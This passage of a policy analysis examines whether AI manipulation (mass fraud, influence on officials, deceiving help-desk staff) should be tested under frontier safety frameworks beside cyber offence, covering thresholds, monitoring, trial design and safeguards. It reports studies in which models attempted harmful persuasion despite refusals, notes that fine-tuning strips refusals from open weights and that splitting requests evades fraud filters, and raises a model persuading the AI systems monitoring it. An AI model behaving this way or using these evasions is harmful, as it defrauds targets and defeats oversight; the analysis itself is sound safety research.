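Fraud works differently. Suppose a gang contacts a million people in a year and each victim loses $2,000. With older tools, one person in a thousand pays, for a total loss of $2 million. A model that writes better and answers every reply raises the rate to three in a thousand and the loss to $6 million.

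| | Older tools | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Share who pay | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Victims | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Losses from one operation | $2 million | $6 million |
| Losses from 500 such operations | $1 billion | $3 billion |

The model accounts for $2 billion of the $3 billion, assuming there would have been 500 gangs without it. Each operation's $6 million is 0.6% of the $1 billion legal floor. To reach the floor alone, a gang would have to contact about 167 million people. Automation makes that conceivable, but the resulting half a million thefts might still not count as a single incident.

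The voluntary floor of $200 billion in losses is much further away. Reaching it would take more than 33,000 of these operations, which together would have to contact four times the world's population. All the fraud that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 came to less than a tenth of that sum. Larger losses per victim would reduce the number of operations needed, but not by enough to make $200 billion likely soon.

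Fraud falls below the voluntary floor because the total loss is too small. It does not meet the legal floor because that floor applies to each incident separately. A single theft of $1.1 billion by one gang therefore counts as severe harm, but $3 billion stolen by 500 gangs between them does not.

Counting by incident makes sense because the 500 operations don't all begin at once. A company that discovers the first twenty can close their accounts, share what it learned with banks and other developers, and retrain the model before most of the damage is done. It has no such opportunity with a blackout. But this reasoning depends on somebody noticing the scams, and a $6 million scam may be too small to attract much notice, particularly if the gangs use models from several companies.

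A model can reach OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold by making ordinary attacks possible in much greater numbers, even if no single attack would be a disaster. The closest equivalent for fraud would be a model that removes the need for staff to chat with victims. OpenAI could reply that hacking can be catastrophic at its extreme, which justifies watching the lower levels too, whereas even very successful fraud would not be catastrophic.

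That reply is a good reason not to halt a model's development because it would be very good at fraud. It is a weaker reason not to measure the ability at all, because victims lose three times as much to 500 small operations as to one $1 billion theft. The floor is partly at fault for this. Google's Tracked Capability Levels, which attach lighter requirements to less extreme harm, would partly solve the problem if the company extended them to manipulation. Google says it may add more of these levels.

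Influence poses a different problem because the floors count only deaths and economic damage. If a foreign government used large numbers of fake voters to tip a close election, nobody might die and the economy might do well. The harm would then fail the severity test even though it was not small. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that deals with severe risks, avoids this by also counting risks to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", and it mentions democratic processes as an example. Under this broader definition, however, reasonable people can disagree completely about whether a campaign was severe, while they are less likely to disagree about whether fifty people died.

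Some manipulation could still reach OpenAI's floors. A campaign that talked large numbers of people out of a treatment they needed could kill thousands, though it would face all the obstacles to mass persuasion. A model that convinced a general that an attack was under way could also kill thousands, and it would need to succeed only once. The expected harm in that case could be large even if the probability were very low, and no experiment comes close to estimating that probability.

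### Is the harm immediate or irreversible?

OpenAI took this test almost word for word from Meta. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's text. Meta said it wanted to focus on the most urgent catastrophes rather than spread its efforts over many theoretical risks.

Ransomware locks a hospital's files within minutes, and nobody can recall a patient's records once they have leaked. Cyber offence therefore passes the test easily, as does a break-in that starts with a deceived employee. A fraud victim also loses money at once and may never get it back, but the total across all victims builds up over months. Opinions shift slowly, and in the experiments they mostly drifted back within months. But what people did in the meantime, such as casting a vote or sending a military order, may be permanent.

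In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google makes the related argument that the scenarios behind its manipulation level have a "lower velocity of harm" and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Google uses this argument only to explain why it doesn't recommend more expensive protection against theft of the model's weights, though people sometimes cite it as a reason against a threshold. Google makes a similar argument about cyber offence, and it has kept a critical level for both manipulation and cyber offence.

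In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the test itself. He thinks it was the only technical ground on which OpenAI could have excluded persuasion, although OpenAI's own explanation refers to severity. He accepts that there is good reason to leave out a harm if society can still muddle through after it begins. But he objects that persuasion may not work like that, because people who have been thoroughly persuaded don't want it undone. He thinks OpenAI was worrying about "mundane and reversible" persuasion, and that future persuasion may be neither.

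He is referring to the "Critical" level of OpenAI's first framework, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, though he thinks the problem would start well below that level. Such a model could presumably also convince people that it was not especially persuasive, and perhaps convince the other AI systems monitoring it, so a company that waited for clear evidence might never get any.

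Present models don't seem to be like this, since in the experiment by Costello and colleagues, corrections undid the conspiracy beliefs that a model had encouraged. Romance fraud is perhaps the nearest thing in ordinary life to his scenario. Victims sometimes defend the swindler against their own families and keep paying, so the harm is hard to stop even though they could, in principle, end it any day.

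Trials on today's models cannot settle whether a much stronger model would be different. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that a new danger may need significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened. Under the European code, which goes further, developers should take account of where adoption and research are heading when the science is too limited for a complete assessment. By that standard, the rapid growth in models' persuasive ability over the past two years would be a reason for concern now, even though it has led to little political harm.

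### The European list of aggravating features

The European code has no equivalent of the five tests, but it lists six "contributing characteristics" that developers should consider when they look for risks. It doesn't say how many a risk must have. The characteristics apply to each threat roughly as follows.

| Feature | Cyber offence | Deceiving staff | Fraud | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
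| Grows with the model's ability | Strongly | Mostly against a few careful targets | Probably | Weakly for the public, unknown for officials |
| Grows with the number of people using the model | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Strongly, if the chatbot itself is biased |
| Happens fast | Hours | Minutes | Days to months | Weeks to years |
| Sets off other harms | Often | Yes, by opening the network | Less often | Possibly, through loss of trust |
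| Hard to reverse | Yes, for stolen data | The same | Often, for the victim | Opinions fade, decisions may not |
| A few people can do great damage | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Only with an audience, or a powerful target |

Cyber offence ranks highest on this list too, but the gap is smaller because a threat can lack one feature without failing outright. A danger also ranks higher if it grows with the number of users, a factor that OpenAI's tests leave out. A covert bias in a chatbot with ten million users could matter far more than the same bias in a chatbot with ten thousand, even if both models were equally persuasive.

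For manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, the list makes no practical difference, because the code already names that risk. The European Commission's text particularly emphasises influence that builds up over several exchanges and that people can't reasonably detect, which fairly describes the case of the minister and his retired diplomat. The six features do matter for fraud, which the code doesn't name. Judging by the table, a developer would have a reasonable case for adding fraud and would risk little by leaving it out.

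This explicit inclusion of manipulation wasn't always certain. Goldman and Kahn report that in April 2025 some members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The European drafters seem to have had the same doubts as OpenAI that month, but they decided to include manipulation.

### Would monitoring after release work better?

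OpenAI's main argument today, set out in its legal framework, is the practical one that many manipulation risks, including influence operations, are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release rather than by evaluations beforehand. This is persuasive for influence operations, because their success depends on who owns the accounts and how many followers they have, and neither exists when a company is testing a model in its laboratory. A score for the writing could not have predicted which of the Russian-linked posts that OpenAI investigated would find readers.

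Stein-Perlman makes a broader version of the argument, although he was discussing biological and cyber misuse. If people can use a model only through the company's servers, the company can withdraw it. He expects that small-scale misuse would probably come first and that somebody would notice it. If that is true of hacking, it should be even more true of manipulation, which usually takes longer.

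Even with monitoring, the company can't see a scam victim's payment, or anything people do on their own computers with stolen or openly published weights. It would also struggle to spot an approach to an official, because a request for help with a friendly letter to one looks like any other request for help with a letter.

A company also needs some idea of what a model can do to decide how closely to monitor it. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI has since built a system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds about 20% to computing costs, so OpenAI requires it only for reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on models at or above a certain level of capability, and for Astra when it uses tools. Although the system looks for misbehaviour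 by the model rather than fraud by customers, monitoring that expensive needs a rule about when to use it. OpenAI could set a capability threshold for manipulation too, and use it to decide when to require monitoring.

OpenAI's other practical argument is that persuasion needs society-wide solutions. When it dropped the category, OpenAI cited its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops ways to record where content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Such records might have helped the Arup employee fooled by deepfakes on a video call. They would do less against written argument. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

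Warnings that explain what AI can do may work better than labels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which such warnings reduced the persuasive effect of AI by about 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%. The warnings caused no detectable loss of trust in AI generally, so a company could use them without driving customers away. This is the best evidence so far for Google's belief in social defences. It conflicts somewhat with *Just the Facts*, in which people changed their minds about as much with a warning about the model's intentions as without one. The two studies covered different subjects and may have worded their warnings differently.

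In the fraud example, a warning that cut the response rate by 48% would reduce it from 0.3% to 0.156%, which is still about one and a half times the rate before the model arrived. The gang won't show the warning, so somebody else would have to deliver it to the right people before they reply. Mowshowitz agrees that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but he doesn't believe that any such response could cope with a model at the old "Critical" level, even with advance notice.

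### Is opinion the wrong thing to test?

Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI was right to drop persuasion, and his approval carries some weight because he is one of the company's harsher critics. But he gave it in a footnote and qualified it. He wasn't very worried about models changing people's views, which OpenAI had focused on, but he was "somewhat worried" about manipulation and deception.

The evidence since then fits his distinction quite well. Models' skill at changing people's views has done little visible political damage, while criminals already use models to deceive people in dating scams. A threshold for deception would need to cover how well a model can pass as somebody else and get a person to do something harmful, but not how persuasive it is on tax policy.

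The critics Goldman and Kahn quoted had other reasons for wanting OpenAI to keep the category. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said that the company had ignored context, since persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI and to people in authoritarian states. This is true, and the experiments on ordinary adults don't address it. But a framework that covers only harms with thousands of casualties would not protect a lonely teenager. Ordinary product rules, which apply whatever a model's score, are better suited to protecting individuals.

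Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception when models were becoming more persuasive. He has turned out to be right that they were, but this does not establish whether they have caused more harm as a result. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but gave no evidence for this.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. The timing does look bad, since OpenAI's models had risen to "medium". However, OpenAI abolished the "low" and "medium" grades for every category at the same time, saying they had no effect on its decisions. The old rules already allowed it to sell a "medium" model. The change removed its obligation to notice if a later model reached "high".

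### Which risks do companies keep?

Bogen's suspicion has since become a more general theory. In Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (July 2026), Andrew Maynard, an academic who studies the risks of new technology, compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He rewrote the paper himself after Anthropic's Fable 5 had helped him with an earlier version. He concludes that a risk tends to survive in a company's own framework if it does well on measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Risks that do badly become "orphans", which nobody in the company has publicly promised to manage.

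Maynard's main example is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its list of risks and then brought back for regulators. He sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly increased in between, but California and the EU had begun to influence the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects and those that regulators select for it.

Two of Maynard's four filters are OpenAI's published tests, so the company would hardly dispute them. It would say that a framework for catastrophes should favour severe dangers that it can measure. Maynard answers that this is how a risk gets overlooked, because a company can define risk so that manipulation can't qualify and then report that it doesn't. The severity floor supports his argument because it includes no measure of political harm.

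A more serious accusation is that companies dropped the risks that were expensive to manage so they could stay competitive, and the evidence for this is mixed. If that were the main reason, cyber offence should have been dropped first. OpenAI's cyber threshold contributed to a pause of about two weeks in some of Astra's training, and its largest training run went on hold, but the company kept the threshold. Limits on manipulation could put customers off, since the abilities that make a model a good manipulator also make it a pleasant and convincing assistant. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether that influenced the decision.

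Google's manipulation level is a possible counterexample, because it appears in the company's main safety framework and not in a separate legal document. But Google announced it in September 2025, two months after the EU published its code, so regulators may have influenced it too. Meta's inclusion of mass scams in its framework is a better counterexample. It suggests that a company can apply tests very like OpenAI's and still include a crime that consists entirely of deceiving people, even when no regulator has asked about fraud in particular.

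## How could manipulation be tested alongside cyber offence in practice?

Developers could fairly easily extend their hacking tests to include deceiving an employee, because the attacker's aim is still to get into a network and testers can count the successes. Fraud and influence would need separate tests. All of these tests need people, who cost more than machines, act differently when they expect a trick, and may object to being deceived.

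### Four arrangements

Companies and regulators have four main options, which they could also combine.

| Arrangement | Deceiving staff | Fraud | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate manipulation threshold | Mostly missed | Covered only if the definition includes it | Covered, including private approaches to officials |
| A deception stage inside cyber evaluations | Covered | Missed | Missed |
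| A threshold defined by an outcome, such as large-scale fraud | Covered if the outcome is a break-in | Covered | Hard to define |
| Monitoring after release, with no threshold | Mostly missed | Large operations covered, but late | Large campaigns covered, private approaches mostly missed |

A separate threshold, such as Google's exploratory level, could alert a company to a model's growing skill at influencing officials before anyone used that skill. But it treats very different skills as one. A model could be below the level for changing political opinions and still be excellent at getting passwords reset.

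A deception stage would test that skill directly, and spear phishing tests are a precedent. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, calls cyber testing "quite mature" and lists spear phishing among the things it already measures, whereas manipulation testing is at an early stage. But separate scores for phishing and hacking don't show whether a model can combine the two skills. A test of this would require the model to start outside the network, choose whom to approach, trick that person into giving up a login and use it before anyone cancelled it. Other models could play the employees on a cyber range, which would keep the test automatic, but simulated people don't reliably respond as real people would.

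Meta's framework already defines a threshold by an outcome, widespread damage from scams. This suits fraud because the threshold applies whether the model succeeds through charm, a cloned voice or volume. Nobody can observe the outcome before release, so the company needs a measurable proxy. It could measure how many victims one operator can keep in conversation, and set the threshold at the point where one person with the model does the work of a 50-person scam office. The figure of 50 would be arbitrary, and actual losses would also depend on how well banks check payments.

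Monitoring works best when an operation is large. The dating-app studio's 4,700 Claude personas left plenty of traces in Anthropic's records, but a single call to a help desk would leave very few. Monitoring also reveals an ability only after a company's customers have it.

A deception stage in intrusion tests, an outcome threshold for fraud and monitoring for public campaigns would together cover most of the cases in the table. The main gap would be private approaches to officials, and that gap is the best reason to keep a manipulation threshold as well.

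### The European taskforce

The European code requires companies to assess manipulation but gives little guidance on what to test. *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), from EPD, a network of democracy organisations, called the code's wording on democratic processes too abstract to act on. It asked for a list of concrete threats to elections, such as vote suppression.

The European Commission's AI Office discusses the code with its signatories in a taskforce. At its third meeting, in March 2026, the taskforce considered how to define realistic manipulation scenarios that could guide companies' tests. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* lists chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content as examples of how the harm might reach people.

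The distinction is useful because each route needs a different test. Someone who uses a biased chatbot knows it's a machine, so researchers can recruit volunteers to talk to it openly. A customer of the dating apps thought he was talking to a woman, so a realistic test has to hide from participants that they're talking to a model. The reader of a fake news article never talks to the model, and a test has to measure whether the article reaches readers. The hospital call is harder to classify. If the model speaks on the phone, the call resembles an application, but if a person reads out a script the model wrote, the technician never deals with the model directly.

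The published accounts of the next meeting, on 17 July, don't mention these scenarios. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the AI Office explained how companies can use data from real-world use to assess risk after release. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* identifies this as part of Measure 3.5 of the code. The AI Office presented such data as a complement to pre-release testing, whereas OpenAI suggests that monitoring may often work better than pre-release testing when the risk is manipulation.

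Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrections, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. But Martino Lena objects that companies still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means and when a test is conclusive. This gives them particular freedom over manipulation, where no standard test exists.

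The European Commission is also building its capacity for cyber testing faster than its capacity for manipulation testing. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that in July the Commission announced a dedicated capacity to evaluate models for cybersecurity, which it expects to be working in 2027, and a secure platform with simulated environments. The AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender with six lots, including one for manipulation and one for cyber offence. For each risk, contractors must deliver workshops, evaluation tools, a standard assessment procedure, and continued monitoring, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter.

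Placing independent evaluators inside AI companies for long periods might help more. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from late November, invites experts to a workshop on this idea in January 2027. The evaluators' access could include records of how people use models and of past incidents. Much of the evidence on fraud is in those records, and outsiders now see only the cases that companies choose to publish.

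### Why people are harder to test than machines

The UK AI Security Institute could run GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest cyber range 12 times, starting from the same network each time, for about $2,000 in model costs. Manipulation tests are harder to repeat. Each attempt needs a new person, because an employee who has fallen for a deceptive phone call will be more careful the next time.

Researchers who warn people about a deception put them on their guard, but if they don't warn them, they are deceiving people who haven't agreed to it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) points to a persuasion study that researchers ran on the ChangeMyView forum without telling its users. The study caused serious ethical concern even though it avoided subjects such as extremism. Researchers can reduce the problem by getting general consent in advance and explaining the deception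 afterwards, but they still can't ethically let a model try to persuade a volunteer to join a terrorist group or take a pensioner's savings.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend safe substitutes for harmful tasks in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. Such substitutes can mislead. In one biology study that CSIS describes, novices with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. But a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-step task. Similarly, a model might write a much better scam script without earning the scammer more money.

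Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on a substitute predict results on similar tasks. In their example, the substitute must explain more than a quarter of the variation, which could still leave up to three-quarters unexplained. Their review of public studies lists only nine results from testing of this kind, eight on chemical, biological and related weapons, one on hacking and none on social engineering. It leaves out the small 2024 spear-phishing trial described earlier.

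The number of people a trial needs depends on how rare success is. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. If a fraction *p* of targets falls for the existing method and a fraction *q* for the model, the usual approximation for the number of people per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)².

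| Success rate with existing tools | Success rate with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | about 30 |
| 10% | 20% | about 325 |
| 1% | 2% | about 3,800 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 13,000 |

The last row uses the response rates from the earlier example of mass fraud. A company could probably test a help desk with a few hundred people, but a realistic test of mass fraud would need tens of thousands. Akbulut and colleagues found that results varied by subject and country, so one large trial may not be enough.

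Small trials can also make a model look safer than it is. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but saw no evidence that it was more effective at manipulating people. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of people changing sides had more than doubled on average, but the trial had too few data points to establish whether the increase was real.

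Large trials take months, while new models arrive much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from cheap automated scores and saving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set level. Vanschoren similarly recommends reserving expensive tests for models that reach a capability threshold or will be used in high-risk settings. For manipulation, researchers would first have to find an automated score that predicts uplift. The frequency of manipulative tactics, the obvious candidate, did not track success in Google's nine studies.

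### A joint test

A company could work with a hospital group with several thousand staff to test deception and hacking together. Management would agree to the test, and staff would hear months beforehand that security exercises might happen at any time during the year. An ethics board would approve the scripts, exclude threats and cruel stories, and ensure that nobody was disciplined for making a mistake.

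The test would compare three groups of callers, each trying to get staff to reset a password:

- professional security testers who specialise in deception, using their normal methods
- people with no such experience, using search engines and other existing tools
- similar people using the new model with its refusals switched off

The company would randomly assign inexperienced callers to use either the existing tools or the model. Each group would call 325 employees, with no employee called more than once. Using many callers would prevent one unusually persuasive person from determining a group's result. Vaccaro and colleagues would also have the model work alone, which matters here because an automated caller could make thousands of calls a day. The company should spread the calls across many departments, since one suspicious employee may warn the rest, and it should count those warnings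 as well as the successful calls.

A successful call would produce a login for a copy of the hospital's network that contained no real patient data. The callers, with or without the model's help, would then try to steal invented records from it. Linking the two stages avoids the main weakness of separate tests. Suppose the model raises the callers' success rate from 10% to 20%, and the share of successful calls that lead to stolen records from 5% to 50%. The share of all calls that end in theft rises from 0.5% to 10%, a twentyfold increase, although the model only doubled the callers' success at deception.

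Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing people's performance with the model by their performance without it. They give a fivefold improvement as an example of a concerning effect. That would be a poor threshold for the phone calls, because a hospital that gave passwords to 25% of ordinary callers could never show a fivefold increase. The ratio is also infinite if the comparison group has no successes and the model's users have just one. A doubling would be a more sensible trigger here, alongside a rule about whether novices with the model do as well as the professionals.

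The company would register these rules with a government institute before the first call:

| Result of the phone calls | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| The data rule out a doubling, and novices with the model do worse than professionals | Release the model as planned and test its successor |
| The data leave either question open | Extend the trial or add safeguards |
| The model at least doubles novices' success, or brings them level with professionals | Add safeguards before release |

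It would also set a limit for the share of calls that end in stolen records.

The middle row prevents a company from treating an unclear result as a safe one. Suppose 32 of the 325 calls with existing tools succeed, and 46 of the 325 with the model. The difference isn't statistically significant, so a company could truthfully report no clear effect. But the success rate with the model is 1.4 times as high, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 2.2, so the model might still have doubled it. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want companies that call a model safe to show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance.

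This test would not cover fraud or influence. For fraud, researchers could extend the week-long WhatsApp experiment by measuring how many volunteers one operator can keep in conversation, with and without a model. For influence on officials, they might recruit retired officials for several weeks of conversation. However, a retired general who knows he is in a study has much less to lose than one in command.

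### Which safeguards would follow?

When a model crosses a cyber threshold, the company may restrict its hacking abilities to vetted specialists. That works because few people have a legitimate need for a working exploit. A company could hardly restrict persuasive writing in the same way, because nearly everyone has legitimate reasons to write a convincing email. It could instead limit the uses that make deception profitable, for example by checking the identity of customers who run hundreds of conversations at once, requiring automated callers to say that they are machines, and sharing details of scams with banks. Better protection against theft of the model's weights would help against both hacking and deception.

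The company could also train the model to refuse. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, has tested how well this works for persuasion. Its August 2025 summary, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), describes a test in which researchers told a model to persuade a user of each of 600 statements, ranging from "cake is better than pie" to calls for kidnapping. A second model played the user, who largely disagreed at first, and a third judged whether each reply attempted to persuade. The test measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds, so it needs no human targets and researchers can repeat it for every new model.

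Models that almost always refused to help with a crime often agreed to persuade somebody else to commit it. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried to persuade the user in around 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. After FAR.AI told Google about its findings, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to attempt persuasion on extreme topics.

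That improvement did not last, since Gemini 3 Pro later complied with almost any request. When Kowal and colleagues removed from the prompt a claim that this was a research study and a plea to persuade "as if your life depends on it", the model still complied 75% of the time on the most harmful topics. It complied about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and 25% on its high one. A company therefore needs to repeat the test for each release and setting. Google has since released newer models.

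*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) applies a similar approach more widely, testing models side by side on harmful requests about hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Such tests can reveal weak refusals, but they can't measure how much a model's help would benefit a criminal.

### Requests that look harmless

A request for help recruiting terrorists is easy to recognise, but a fraudulent email may contain nothing unusual. "I've lost my phone and need the scans before tomorrow's operation" is a reasonable message from a surgeon but an attack if an impostor sends it. A model asked to write the message can't verify who will send it.

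Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues look for signs of fraud in the request instead. They generated 50 variants of each of 35 malicious prompts to test several kinds of filter that check a request before the model writes anything. Every variant contained at least two of three main parts: analysing a target's personal information, working it into a type of scam, and imitating someone's writing style. A careful criminal could research the target separately and ask the model only for a short, friendly email. That request would contain far fewer signs of fraud for a filter to detect.

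Even an accurate filter would cause many false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for help with an email is fraudulent, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 fraudulent ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged requests would be fraudulent, so refusing them all would annoy many honest customers. A company has better evidence when it looks at a whole account, because few honest users ask for the same romantic message in 200 different names.

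### When the weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it, and anyone can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. FAR.AI found that GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, refused 10% to 40% of requests to persuade people of the most harmful statements, but almost never refused after some extra training on harmful examples. Some open models comply without extra training. In a student project that repeated part of the FAR.AI test, Begmuratov found that four open-weight models tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time.

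Monitoring after release is therefore a weak plan for an open model. A developer would have to test the model with its refusals removed before deciding whether to publish the weights, since publication could not be reversed. If the model crossed a threshold, the only sure safeguard would be to keep the weights private.

Other organisations can still protect the people a criminal might target. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) warns that models let far more people run spear-phishing attacks, but adds that models can also help detect the messages before they reach anyone. Banks can delay unusual payments. A hospital can require its help desk to call staff back on a number already in its records before resetting a password. This would have stopped the caller on Friday evening, whether or not a model had written her script.
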